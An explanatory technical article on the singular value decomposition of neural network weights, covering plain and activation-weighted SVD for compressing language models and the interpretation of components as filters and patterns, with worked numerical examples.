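# Activation-weighted and data-aware singular value decomposition of neural network weights

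## What is the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix?

A neural network consists largely of layers that multiply a vector by a matrix of learned weights. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength. Engineers use it to shrink networks by dropping the weak parts of the sum. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks compute, treat the same parts as candidate explanations of what a layer does. Both groups rank the parts by strength, which the plain SVD computes from the weights alone. Newer, data-aware variants also take account of the inputs that a layer receives in practice, or of how much the network's errors depend on each weight. Engineers developed these variants to compress models, and the directions they find may not reflect the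 network's workings any better than those from the plain SVD.

A linear layer computes y = Wx. The input x holds d_in numbers, the output y holds d_out numbers, and W has d_out rows and d_in columns. (Many layers also add a constant vector, which the SVD leaves alone.) The vectors x and y are activations: a language model computes fresh ones for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, while W stays fixed after training. The SVD of W is

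W = σ₁u₁vâ‚áµ€ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₚuₚvₚᵀ,

or W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ for short, where p is the smaller of d_in and d_out. The input directions vᵢ have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do the output directions uᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are never negative, and by convention they run from largest to smallest. Each product uᵢvᵢᵀ is a matrix of rank one, which means that its output is always some multiple of uᵢ, whatever goes in.

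Applying the sum to an input x gives Wx = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ. In each term, the dot product vᵢᵀx measures how much of the direction vᵢ the input contains, σᵢ scales that amount, and uᵢ is the output direction. W therefore maps vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ. Geometrically, W turns the sphere of unit-length inputs into an ellipsoid whose semi-axis lengths are the singular values (Higham, 2015, *The Singular Value Decomposition*).

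### A 2×2 case by hand

Take W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its input directions are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the directions that WᵀW rescales without turning, and its singular values are the square roots of the scale factors. Here WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). It multiplies (1, 1) by 45 and (1, −1) by 5. So

- σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71, with v₁ = (1, 1)/√2
- σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24, with v₂ = (1, −1)/√2

Multiplying each vᵢ by W and dividing by σᵢ gives the output directions, u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10. The first rank-one part has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the second has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The two parts add up to W.

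For the input (2, 1), the first part contributes (4.5, 13.5) and the second contributes (1.5, −0.5). They add up to (6, 13), the same output W gives. Dropping the second part would make the output slightly wrong, and the next question is whether another rank-one matrix could do better.

### The best approximation of a given rank

Truncating the SVD means keeping the first k parts and discarding the rest, which leaves a matrix Wₖ. The usual measure of its distance from W is the Frobenius norm of the difference, ‖W − Wₖ‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to W than Wₖ, and the squared distance equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. In the example, the squared entries of the discarded part are 2.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 5, or σ₂².

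The theorem is named after Eckart and Young, who wanted to summarise a table of people's scores on a battery of tests. Their paper, *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (1936), first shows that a best approximation can use the same input and output directions as the original matrix. That leaves only its strengths μᵢ to choose, and the squared distance simplifies to Σᵢ(σᵢ − μᵢ)². Since at most k of the μᵢ can be nonzero, the best choice is to set them to the k largest singular values.

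In *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition*, Stewart (1993) traces the decomposition to Eugenio Beltrami in 1873 and, independently, Camille Jordan in 1874. He credits Erhard Schmidt with first using it for optimal low-rank approximation, in 1907 work on integral equations.

Eckart and Young stated the criterion behind their theorem as "every element of the given matrix being given equal weight". That may be a reasonable default for a table of test scores. But an error in a network layer's weight matters because it changes the layer's outputs, and the size of that change depends on the inputs.

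### The assumption of equal input directions

Let Ŵ be any approximation of W, and let D = W − Ŵ be the error in the weights. On an input x the layer's output is then wrong by Dx. The squared length of that error equals tr(D xxᵀ Dᵀ), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only xxᵀ varies from one input to the next, so averaging over inputs gives

E‖Dx‖² = tr(D C Dᵀ), with C = E[xxᵀ].

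*IO-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, uses the same trace step. *CARE* (2026), another compression paper, writes the average error as a Frobenius norm weighted by the square root of C, which is ‖D√C‖_F² in the notation used here.

C is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. With n recorded inputs as the columns of a matrix X, it is XXᵀ/n. For any direction d of length one, dᵀCd is the average squared size of the activations along d, their activation energy in that direction. Now suppose that all directions have the same energy c. Then C is c times the identity matrix, and the formula collapses to

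E‖Dx‖² = c‖D‖_F².

Under this assumption, the expected squared output error is c times the squared Frobenius error in the weights, so truncating the plain SVD minimizes both for a given rank. Inputs spread evenly over a sphere satisfy the assumption. In the 2×2 case, unit-length inputs spread evenly around a circle have c = 1/2, so truncation to rank one gives an average squared output error of 5/2 = 2.5.

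The inputs need not follow any particular distribution, as long as their energy is equal in all directions. That much is necessary if the two errors are to agree for every possible D. To see why, let D have dᵀ as its only nonzero row: the output error is then dᵀCd, the squared weight error is 1, and the ratio is the same for every d only if C is a multiple of the identity. (For one particular W, the plain truncation can still happen to be the best one when C is not.)

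Truncation also minimises the worst output error over all unit-length inputs. This follows from Higham's statement of the theorem, which covers a second norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector. In that norm too, Wₖ is a best approximation, with error σₖ₊₁. But this guarantee applies to all input directions equally, including those that no real input takes.

Papers use different terms for C. The covariance matrix is the same average after subtracting the mean input from every x, so it equals C when that mean is zero. Compression papers often use "covariance" without subtracting the mean, as *Complete-SVD* (Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues, 2026) does. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) uses the more exact term "activation second moment", though for XXᵀ without the division by n. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that makes the inputs uncorrelated with equal variance.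 If SSᵀ = C and S is invertible, the second-moment matrix of z = S⁻¹x is the identity, so this is whitening when the mean is zero. Even when the mean is not zero, z satisfies the equal-directions assumption.

Estimating C requires a sample of inputs, called the calibration data. Kalle and colleagues use 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens each from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) points out that these methods usually fix the approximation using one such sample and then apply it to every later input.

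### When singular vectors are unique

If the singular values are all different and nonzero, W determines each pair uᵢ, vᵢ up to a shared sign. Flipping the sign of both vectors leaves their product unchanged, so the SVD by itself does not determine which way along a direction is positive.

Equal singular values leave much more freedom in choosing the singular vectors. If σ₁ = σ₂, we can rotate v₁ and v₂ within the plane they span, and u₁ and u₂ by the same angle within theirs, without changing the sum of the two rank-one parts. W therefore determines the two planes, but the axes within them are arbitrary and often chosen by the numerical routine.

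Nearly equal singular values cause almost the same problem. Vu (2010) gives an example in *Singular vectors under random perturbation*. The diagonal matrix with entries 1.001 and 0.999 has singular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing it to the matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1) moves no entry by more than 0.001 and leaves the singular values unchanged, but it rotates both singular vectors by 45 degrees. Even smaller changes can have the same effect if the gap between the singular values shrinks with them.

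Adding a matrix E to W changes each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of E, as Higham notes. The bounds on singular vectors also depend on the gaps between singular values. For the leading singular vector, Vu cites a theorem of Wedin's that bounds the sine of the angle between the original and perturbed vectors by a constant times the largest singular value of E, divided by the gap σ₁ − σ₂. Later singular values have neighbours both above and below, so the bounds for individual vectors in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) require a gap on both sides.

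The subspace spanned by a group of singular vectors can be stable even when the individual vectors are not. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version of Wedin's theorem in which the space spanned by the first r singular vectors moves little if the perturbation E is small compared with the gap between σᵣ and σᵣ₊₁, however close together the first r singular values are. Blackford (2000) concludes in *Conditioning* that users with a cluster of close singular values may want to compute a basis for the whole subspace rather than the individual vectors.

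This matters for large layers because they have many singular values, all between 0 and σ₁. If a matrix has 4,096 of them, the average gap between neighbouring values is at most σ₁/4,095, or about 0.02% of the largest. Some gaps will be far wider, particularly near the top, so others must be narrower. Further training, or rounding the weights to fewer bits, could mix singular directions with close singular values while barely changing what the layer computes.

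### Compression and interpretation

The mixing is mostly harmless for compression. If two singular values are nearly equal and we can keep only one of the two parts, dropping either part gives nearly the same weight error.

Storing Wₖ as a product of two thin matrices can save space. *SAES-SVD* (2026) splits each singular value evenly between them, so one factor holds the columns √σᵢ uᵢ and the other the rows √σᵢ vᵢᵀ. Together they contain k(d_in + d_out) numbers, against d_in·d_out for W. In a square layer of width 4,096, rank 1,024 halves the storage and rank 2,048 saves nothing. The method is therefore useful only if the singular values fall quickly enough to discard well over half of them. Higham's 1,067 × 1,600 photograph of a blackboard easily meets this condition. Stored at rank 40, it takes up 6 percent of the original space, with some visible loss. Trained weights are harder to compress.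 *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) warns that a pretrained language model may have layers whose weights are not close to low rank, and Kalle and colleagues report that plain truncation severely degrades large language models.

Such reports usually give a compression ratio and a perplexity. Here, the compression ratio is the share of parameters removed, either from the whole model or from its linear layers only. Kalle and colleagues use the term for the share kept in the compressed layers, so their ratio of 0.9 means that 10 percent of the parameters in those layers were removed. Perplexity measures a language model's prediction error on text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual next token. In Kalle and colleagues' table, the uncompressed Llama 3-8B, a language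 model from Meta, has a perplexity of 6.1 on WikiText-2, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

Interpretation relies more on the individual vectors. The online tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares each part to a neuron, with vᵢ as the input direction it detects and uᵢ as the direction it writes to. The tutorial notes that, unlike a neuron, the SVD has no nonlinear step between detecting and writing. The SVD's directions must also all be at right angles, which is impossible for a network's neurons when they outnumber the dimensions of their input, as they often do. Researchers have nevertheless published interpretations of plain singular vectors in trained language models.

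This interpretation of vᵢ and uᵢ is a claim about features, mechanisms, or both. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers often assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that researchers can describe, and can remove or change, separately from the rest. Every matrix has an SVD, even one filled with random numbers, so finding a vᵢ and a uᵢ is not by itself evidence of a feature or a mechanism.

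Eckart and Young asked whether the parts of the decomposition of a table of test scores could represent the independent abilities behind people's performance. To check this, they proposed giving the same tests to two separate groups of people and decomposing each group's table of scores separately. If the directions on the test side agreed within reasonable error, they argued, this interpretation would be appropriate.

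## Why can the largest singular values pick the wrong directions?

The identity E‖Dx‖² = tr(D C Dᵀ) also shows what it costs to drop each part of W. Let the weight error D (many papers write ΔW) be the sum of the discarded parts σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. On an input x, the output is then wrong by Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ. Because the uᵢ are perpendicular and have length one, the squared length of this error is the sum of the squared coefficients. Averaging over inputs gives

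E‖Dx‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ² (vᵢᵀCvᵢ), summed over the discarded parts.

Dropping a part therefore adds squared output error equal to its squared singular value times the activation energy along its input direction. If one singular value is three times another, dropping the part with the smaller value still adds more error when its input direction has more than nine times the energy of the other's.

Keeping the largest singular values can pick the wrong directions only if the layer's inputs have more energy in some directions than in others. *SVD-LLM* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, attributes the severe accuracy loss from plain truncation to the high variance of the layers' inputs. High variance cannot be the whole explanation, because making every input ten times larger multiplies the squared output error from dropping each direction by 100 and leaves the ranking of directions unchanged.

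### A two-dimensional example

Take W = diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its outputs are 3x₁ and x₂, and its input directions are the two coordinate axes. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with E[x₁²] = 0.01 and E[x₂²] = 4. The average squared output is then 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 4 = 4.09. A rank-one truncation has to give up one of the two parts:

| Part kept | Squared weight error | Average squared output error | Share of output energy lost |
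|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (σ = 3) | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| x₂ (σ = 1) | 9 | 0.09 | 2% |

The plain SVD keeps x₁, because that gives the smaller weight error, and so loses nearly all of the output.

Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of C, which are the largest and smallest activation energies in any direction. The output error of plain truncation is at most λ_max/λ_min times the best achievable at the same rank. This is because the average output error for any D lies between λ_min‖D‖_F² and λ_max‖D‖_F², and no matrix of the same rank has a smaller weight error than the plain truncation. Here the bound is 400, and the actual ratio is 4/0.09, or about 44. The bound is 1 when C is a multiple of the identity, and there is no bound when some direction has no energy.

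### Inputs that fill only part of the space

*DRONE* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021), another compression paper, gives an example of that last case. W is a full-rank 5×5 matrix with columns (7, 9, 6, 4, 1), (0, 6, 1, 3, 2), (2, 7, 8, 2, 2), (3, 5, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 3, 4, 2). Every input lies in a plane and has the form x = ap + bq, where a and b are scalars, p = (2, 2, 5, 5, 4) and q = (1, 1, 2, 2, 6).

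Because W is linear, Wx = a(Wp) + b(Wq), so a replacement only has to compute a and b from x and use them to combine the fixed vectors Wp = (43, 90, 66, 45, 29) and Wq = (23, 39, 41, 37, 21). The dot product of x with r = (−1, −1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) is a, since r · p = 1 and r · q = 0. Similarly, the dot product of x with s = (−0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.25) is b. The rank-2 matrix (Wp)rᵀ + (Wq)sᵀ therefore agrees with W on every input in the plane, whereas plain truncation to rank 2 does not.

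This replacement approximates the weights themselves very poorly. Its top-left entry is −54.5, while W's is 7, and that difference alone puts it further from W in the Frobenius norm than a matrix of zeros. Its output is also far from W's for the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which lies outside the plane. Other rank-2 matrices, such as the one that projects x onto the plane and then applies W, match W on the plane and stay closer to it elsewhere, but inputs from the plane alone give no reason to prefer them.

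Real inputs are rarely confined so neatly. *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Saab, 2025) assumes only that a layer's outputs match those of some unknown rank-r layer, up to random noise and a small leftover error. It proves that the rank-r weights that best fit the outputs on a sample recover the unknown layer's outputs, with an average error that shrinks towards the size of the leftover error as the sample grows. For plain truncation, the same argument leaves a term containing the output error of W − Wᵣ, which the paper cannot bound without more information about the inputs and the singular values. The lack of a guarantee does not prove that plain truncation fails in trained networks.

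### Singular values in BERT

The inputs can overturn the ranking more easily when the singular values are closer together. Chen and colleagues found that in the weight matrices of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the top 50 percent of the singular values accounted for only about 60 percent of their sum. The average value in the top half is therefore about 1.5 times the average in the bottom half. If two parts have those average values, the weaker one needs 1.5², or 2.25, times as much input energy to cancel the difference in strength.

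Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization*, tested whether the small singular values matter in practice. They used a 12-layer BERT trained on STS-B, which involves scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning. In each layer, they sorted the singular values by size and split them into ten equal groups. Then they removed one group at a time, from all layers at once, and measured how far performance fell.

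Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did about as much harm as removing the second-largest tenth, which by construction accounts for more of the weights' squared size. If singular values measured importance, removing each successively smaller group would have done less harm. Somewhere in the network, then, the size of a singular value must not have matched its importance. The test covered one model on one task and does not show which layers were responsible.

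Nor does it show why. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, a vector that records how the network's error responds to small changes in that output. To first order, removing part i changes the loss on one input by

−σᵢ (vᵢᵀx)(uᵢᵀg).

The plain ranking uses only σᵢ. A part with a small σᵢ could still matter because inputs contain a lot of vᵢ, or because the loss is sensitive to changes along uᵢ. Hsu and colleagues removed each group from every layer, so errors could also have compounded from layer to layer. Their explanation, that the SVD's objective leaves out each parameter's effect on the task, is compatible with all three possibilities.

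To narrow down the cause, one could compute σᵢ²(vᵢᵀCvᵢ) for every singular component and sum it within each tenth. If the smallest tenth caused about as much output error as the second-largest tenth, the inputs could explain the result. If it caused far less, the cause would have to be in the rest of the network.

Weight gradients alone would not separate the two causes, because the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is gᵢxⱼ. A large input xⱼ can produce a large gradient even if the loss is no more sensitive to output i than to others. *Less is MoE* (2026) computed Fisher scores, which add up squared loss gradients, for the internal dimensions of Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model that divides its work among many small subnetworks. The twelve dimensions with the highest scores were also extreme outliers in activation size. The paper cautions that such a correlation is partly built into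 the score.

### How uneven are real activations?

In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024) measured how much of its weights' rank an image classifier uses. They projected each weight matrix onto the directions that its inputs and outputs occupy, and searched for the smallest subspaces that kept the loss of accuracy within a set tolerance. The layers of ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer trained on the ImageNet photo collection, had on average 81 percent of the maximum possible rank before this projection and 20 percent after it. Fine-tuning then restored the original accuracy. Across the 16 ImageNet models they tested, the average rank after projection ranged from 20 to 86 percent of the maximum, and a very small model had the highest.

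For language models, *Lillama* (2024) reports that transformer activations are closer to low rank than the weights are. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, give more detailed counts. They recorded the residual stream, the running vector that each token carries through the network and to which each block of layers adds its output. They then counted the principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, needed to reach a given share of the total variance. In the middle layers, on English text, the counts were:

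| Model | Dimensions | For 50% of variance | For 70% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 100 | 212 | 451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 896 | 2,279 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 130 | 794 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In BERT-Base, 100 directions hold half of the variance and the other 668 share the rest, so the average variance in the first group is about 6.7 times that in the second. This is well above the factor of 2.25 from BERT's singular values, which makes reversals plausible in the model that Hsu and colleagues tested but does not establish them. The energy along vᵢ is an average of the energies along the principal axes of C, weighted by how closely vᵢ lines up with each. If every vᵢ were spread evenly over all the axes, they would all have the same energy, and the ranking by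 singular value would stay the same however uneven C was.

Principal component analysis also subtracts the mean input μ and uses the covariance matrix Σ. Since C = Σ + μμᵀ, the average output error is tr(D Σ Dᵀ) + ‖Dμ‖², where the second term is the squared size of a constant shift in the output. Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *LatentLLM* that the covariance becomes the right matrix if the layer has a bias vector and we adjust it after compression, because the adjustment can cancel the shift. Otherwise, the μμᵀ term gives extra weight to errors along the direction of the mean.

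### A few enormous coordinates

The single components in the last two rows of the table coincide with unusually large coordinates. Li and Subramani found activations as large as about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. According to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), researchers first noticed such outliers when they caused failures in models running at low numerical precision.

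The most extreme cases, called massive activations, are pervasive in language models, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In these cases, a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a single token position, and they barely change from one input to the next (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). Ordinary outlier channels, by contrast, are coordinates that are large across many tokens (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). Neither kind seems inevitable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained without the usual outliers by replacing Adam, the standard training algorithm.

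Squaring makes these coordinates count for even more. Suppose that one coordinate is 1,000 times its typical size on one token in every 2,048. Its average energy is then about 490 times the typical value, even though it is unremarkable on all the other tokens. But many current models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before multiplying it by the weights. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, that step alone would bring the coordinate's average energy down to about three times the typical value. Variance in the raw residual stream can therefore greatly exaggerate how uneven a layer's actual inputs are. (BERT applies its rescaling at the end of each block, so this objection has less force there.)

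Activations vary more in some directions than others even when the vectors have equal length. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled every residual-stream vector to length one and found that 30 principal components accounted for 40 to 90 percent of the variability in six language models with roughly 5,000 dimensions. Every prompt gave a few solved examples before the question, and this shared format probably made the activations more alike than ordinary text would.

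The rescaling also does not directly apply to the down-projection, the last matrix in a transformer's feed-forward block, because its inputs come straight from a nonlinear step. To study these inputs, Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained Llama-style models of 70 to 250 million parameters at eight feed-forward widths. They measured effective dimension in two ways from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the inputs' covariance matrix. The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², mostly reflects the strongest directions; for energies of 4 and 0.01, as in the diagonal example, it is 1.005. An entropy-based count gives more weight to the many weak directions. The extra width mostly added directions with little energy. Doubling the width roughly doubled the entropy-based count but raised the participation ratio by only about 30 to 50 percent, with a lot of scatter between layers.

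The choice of measure also explains the seemingly contradictory results of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025). In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, they report an effective rank of around 90 percent of the available dimensions for the residual stream, and about 60 percent for the outputs of attention blocks, which move information between tokens. Their measure is also based on entropy, but it uses standard deviations where C uses variances. A direction with ten times the standard deviation of another counts ten times as much in their measure and 100 times as much in the output error. They also subtracted the mean and excluded vectors of extreme length.

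Wang and colleagues then tested how many directions the rest of the network needs. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they removed all the activations of one type and restored them one direction at a time, strongest first. For attention outputs, restoring 39.1 percent of the directions was enough to recover over 99 percent of the lost performance, as measured by the model's loss. The residual stream required 96.9 percent. Many directions with little activation energy evidently still mattered to the model's predictions, so ranking by energy alone would also discard directions the network uses.

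## How are a layer's inputs built into the decomposition?

Plain truncation minimises ‖D‖_F² rather than the average output error tr(D C Dᵀ), so it ignores the inputs' second-moment matrix C. The activation-weighted SVD uses C to change coordinates before truncating. It multiplies W by a factor of C, chosen so that the ordinary squared error in the new matrix equals the layer's output error.

### The derivation

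Let W′ be the replacement for W, so that D = W − W′, and assume for now that C is invertible. There is then an invertible square matrix S with SSᵀ = C. Substituting SSᵀ for C gives

E‖(W − W′)x‖² = tr(D SSᵀ Dᵀ) = ‖(W − W′)S‖_F².

S now replaces the whole calibration sample. Kalle and colleagues' sample contains 524,288 inputs, but for a layer of width 4,096, S has only 4,096 columns and gives the same error for every W′. *Compressing Large Language Models using Low Rank and Low Precision Decomposition* (Saha, Sagan and colleagues, 2024) replaces its calibration matrix with a square one in the same way.

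Multiplying by an invertible matrix leaves the rank unchanged. Choosing the best W′ of rank k therefore amounts to choosing the best rank-k approximation of WS, and by the Eckart–Young theorem that is the truncated SVD of WS. So we write WS = UΣVᵀ, keep the k largest singular values, and multiply by S⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates:

W′ = UₖΣₖVₖᵀS⁻¹.

No other matrix of rank k or less has a smaller average squared output error on the calibration inputs. If we keep everything, the same steps write W itself as a sum,

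W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢrᵢᵀ, with rᵢ = S⁻ᵀvᵢ,

where S⁻ᵀ is the transpose of S⁻¹. Each term is one component of the activation-weighted SVD. From here on, σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ belong to WS, and their counterparts for W alone carry the word "plain".

### What each component costs

Dropping component i produces the weight error D = σᵢuᵢrᵢᵀ. Multiplying D by S gives σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Because uᵢ and vᵢ have length one, the squared entries of this matrix sum to σᵢ², so the average squared output error is exactly σᵢ².

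Dropping several components gives DS = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ over the dropped ones. Its squared norm contains a cross term for every pair i ≠ j, equal to σᵢσⱼ(uᵢᵀuⱼ)(vᵢᵀvⱼ). Both dot products are zero, so the total cost is the sum of the dropped σᵢ². *SVD-LLM* proves the same two results with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, without the division by n. That makes every singular value larger by a factor of √n and changes nothing else. (Its loss is the unsquared norm, so there a single component costs σᵢ.)

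The costs of plain parts add up as well, as the previous section showed, but each of those costs is a squared singular value times an activation energy. Here the energy factor is always one. To see why, call rᵢᵀx the component's reading of the input x. The average product of two readings is

E[(rᵢᵀx)(rⱼᵀx)] = rᵢᵀCrⱼ = vᵢᵀvⱼ,

which is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Every reading has the same average squared size, so σᵢ alone determines how much the component contributes to the output.

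This works only if S is a true factor of C. With any other invertible matrix, the loss from dropping a component again depends on a factor that its singular value does not include. *SVD-LLM* gives an example for scaling by channel, which uses a diagonal matrix of typical channel sizes. In that example, dropping the singular value 0.1 causes a larger loss (1.1) than dropping 0.9 does (0.7).

### The principal components of the output

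Multiplying WS by its own transpose removes V:

WCWᵀ = (WS)(WS)ᵀ = UΣVᵀVΣᵀUᵀ = UΣΣᵀUᵀ.

The matrix on the left is the second-moment matrix of the layer's output, since E[yyᵀ] = W E[xxᵀ] Wᵀ for y = Wx. Its eigenvectors are the output directions uᵢ, and σᵢ² is the average squared size of the output along uᵢ. The uᵢ are therefore the principal components of the layer's output, computed without subtracting the mean, and we can find them from recorded outputs without knowing W.

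The truncation also takes a simpler form. Since UₖᵀWS = ΣₖVₖᵀ, we have

W′ = UₖUₖᵀW.

The compressed layer projects W's outputs onto the span of their first k principal components. This gives a second proof that the truncation is optimal. The outputs of any rank-k layer lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so the layer's error is at least the average squared distance from the true outputs to that subspace. Principal component analysis finds the subspace that minimizes this distance, and UₖUₖᵀW achieves the minimum.

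The optimality theorem in *Swift-SVD* (2026) states that, on the calibration inputs, the outputs of the best replacement are the truncated SVD of the original outputs. UₖUₖᵀW is attractive in practice because computing it requires neither S nor S⁻¹. The vectors rᵢ that multiply the input don't require them either, because multiplying uᵢᵀWS = σᵢvᵢᵀ on the right by S⁻¹ gives rᵢ = Wᵀuᵢ/σᵢ whenever σᵢ is not zero.

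### Two correlated inputs

Let W be the 2×2 identity, so the layer copies its input, and let C have rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The two inputs have equal energy and are strongly correlated. We want to replace W with a rank-one matrix.

Both plain singular values are 1, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as singular vectors. Scaling by channel does not remove this ambiguity, because both channels have the same size and the scaling multiplies W by a single number. If a numerical routine returns the coordinate axes, it will keep one channel and drop the other, which gives an error of 1 out of a total output energy of 2.

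With the full C, WCWᵀ equals C. Its eigenvalues are 1.9 along (1, 1)/√2 and 0.1 along (1, −1)/√2. The best replacement keeps the first direction. All four of its entries are 0.5, so both outputs are the average of the two inputs, and its error is 0.1. Keeping only the first channel and using it to predict the second, with rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), gives an error of 0.19. Most of the improvement over an error of 1 therefore comes from using the correlation, and the rest comes from choosing the best direction.

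Because W is the identity, this is ordinary principal component analysis of the inputs. The weights affect the result once they stretch some directions more than others.

### Does the choice of S matter?

Many matrices S satisfy SSᵀ = C. *SVD-LLM* uses the Cholesky factor, which has zeros above the diagonal and takes little computation. *CARE* uses the symmetric square root √C, which has the same eigenvectors as C and eigenvalues equal to the square roots of C's.

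The choice has no effect on the components. If S and T are both invertible factors of C, let Q = S⁻¹T. Then QQᵀ = S⁻¹CS⁻ᵀ = I, so Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and T = SQ. Hence WT = UΣVᵀQ = UΣ(QᵀV)ᵀ. The output directions and singular values are unchanged, and each vᵢ becomes Qᵀvᵢ. Mapping back undoes the rotation:

T⁻ᵀQᵀvᵢ = S⁻ᵀQQᵀvᵢ = S⁻ᵀvᵢ = rᵢ.

In the correlated example, the symmetric root gives v₁ ≈ (0.71, 0.71), while the Cholesky factor gives v₁ ≈ (0.97, 0.22). Both give the same r₁ ≈ (0.51, 0.51). An interpreter should therefore never read vᵢ as an input direction, because it is expressed in the whitened coordinates and its entries depend on the software's arbitrary choice of root.

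### Filters and patterns

The vector rᵢ is the component's filter. It measures how much of the component an input contains, but it need not resemble the inputs that contain a lot of it. To see what those inputs have in common, we can average the inputs after weighting each by its reading:

pᵢ = E[x(rᵢᵀx)] = Crᵢ = Svᵢ.

This is the component's pattern. W maps it to the output direction, since Wpᵢ = WSvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ.

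The distinction comes from neuroimaging, where researchers train linear decoders to estimate a mental state as a weighted sum of measurement channels. They had often taken a large weight to mean that the brain area behind the channel was involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show why this can fail in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the decoder's weights are (1, −1). Channel 2 gets as much weight as channel 1 although it contains none of the signal.

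We can treat this decoder as a layer with W = (1, −1). If signal and disturbance are uncorrelated, with mean zero and energies 1 and 4, then C has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). The single component has σ = 1, filter (1, −1) and pattern C(1, −1) = (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone. The plain SVD gives the input direction (1, −1)/√2, which is the filter scaled to unit length, and no separate pattern.

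Haufe and colleagues prove that if the columns of a matrix F are filters, the matching patterns are the columns of ΣₓFΣₛ⁻¹, where Σₓ and Σₛ are the covariance matrices of the data and the readings, respectively. They also show that these patterns give the best least-squares reconstruction of the data from the readings. For the activation-weighted SVD with zero-mean inputs, Σₓ is C and Σₛ is the identity, so the formula reduces to pᵢ = Crᵢ.

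Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, meaning it carries no information about the target by itself but helps to cancel noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that patterns remove suppressors completely in linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two classes. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in channel 1, but the best filter is proportional to (1, 2), with twice the weight on the uninformative channel. The filter's output correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone. The corresponding pattern is proportional to (1, 0).

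*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) applied the distinction to neural networks and warned that disturbances largely determine the direction of a linear model's weight vector. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applied it to concept activation vectors, which are directions in activation space that researchers fit to a labelled concept. The pattern version of such a vector is the covariance between the activations and the label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The pattern pᵢ follows the same formula when the inputs have mean zero, with the component's reading in place of the human label.

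The filter rᵢ is the right vector for predicting how a component will respond to an intervention or to what an earlier layer adds, because adding a small vector d to the input changes the reading rᵢᵀx by rᵢᵀd. The pattern pᵢ describes what the inputs typically look like when the component is active, and it is the vector to compare with a proposed feature direction. Removing a component from an input requires both vectors. Replacing x with x − (rᵢᵀx)pᵢ sets reading i to zero and leaves every other reading unchanged.

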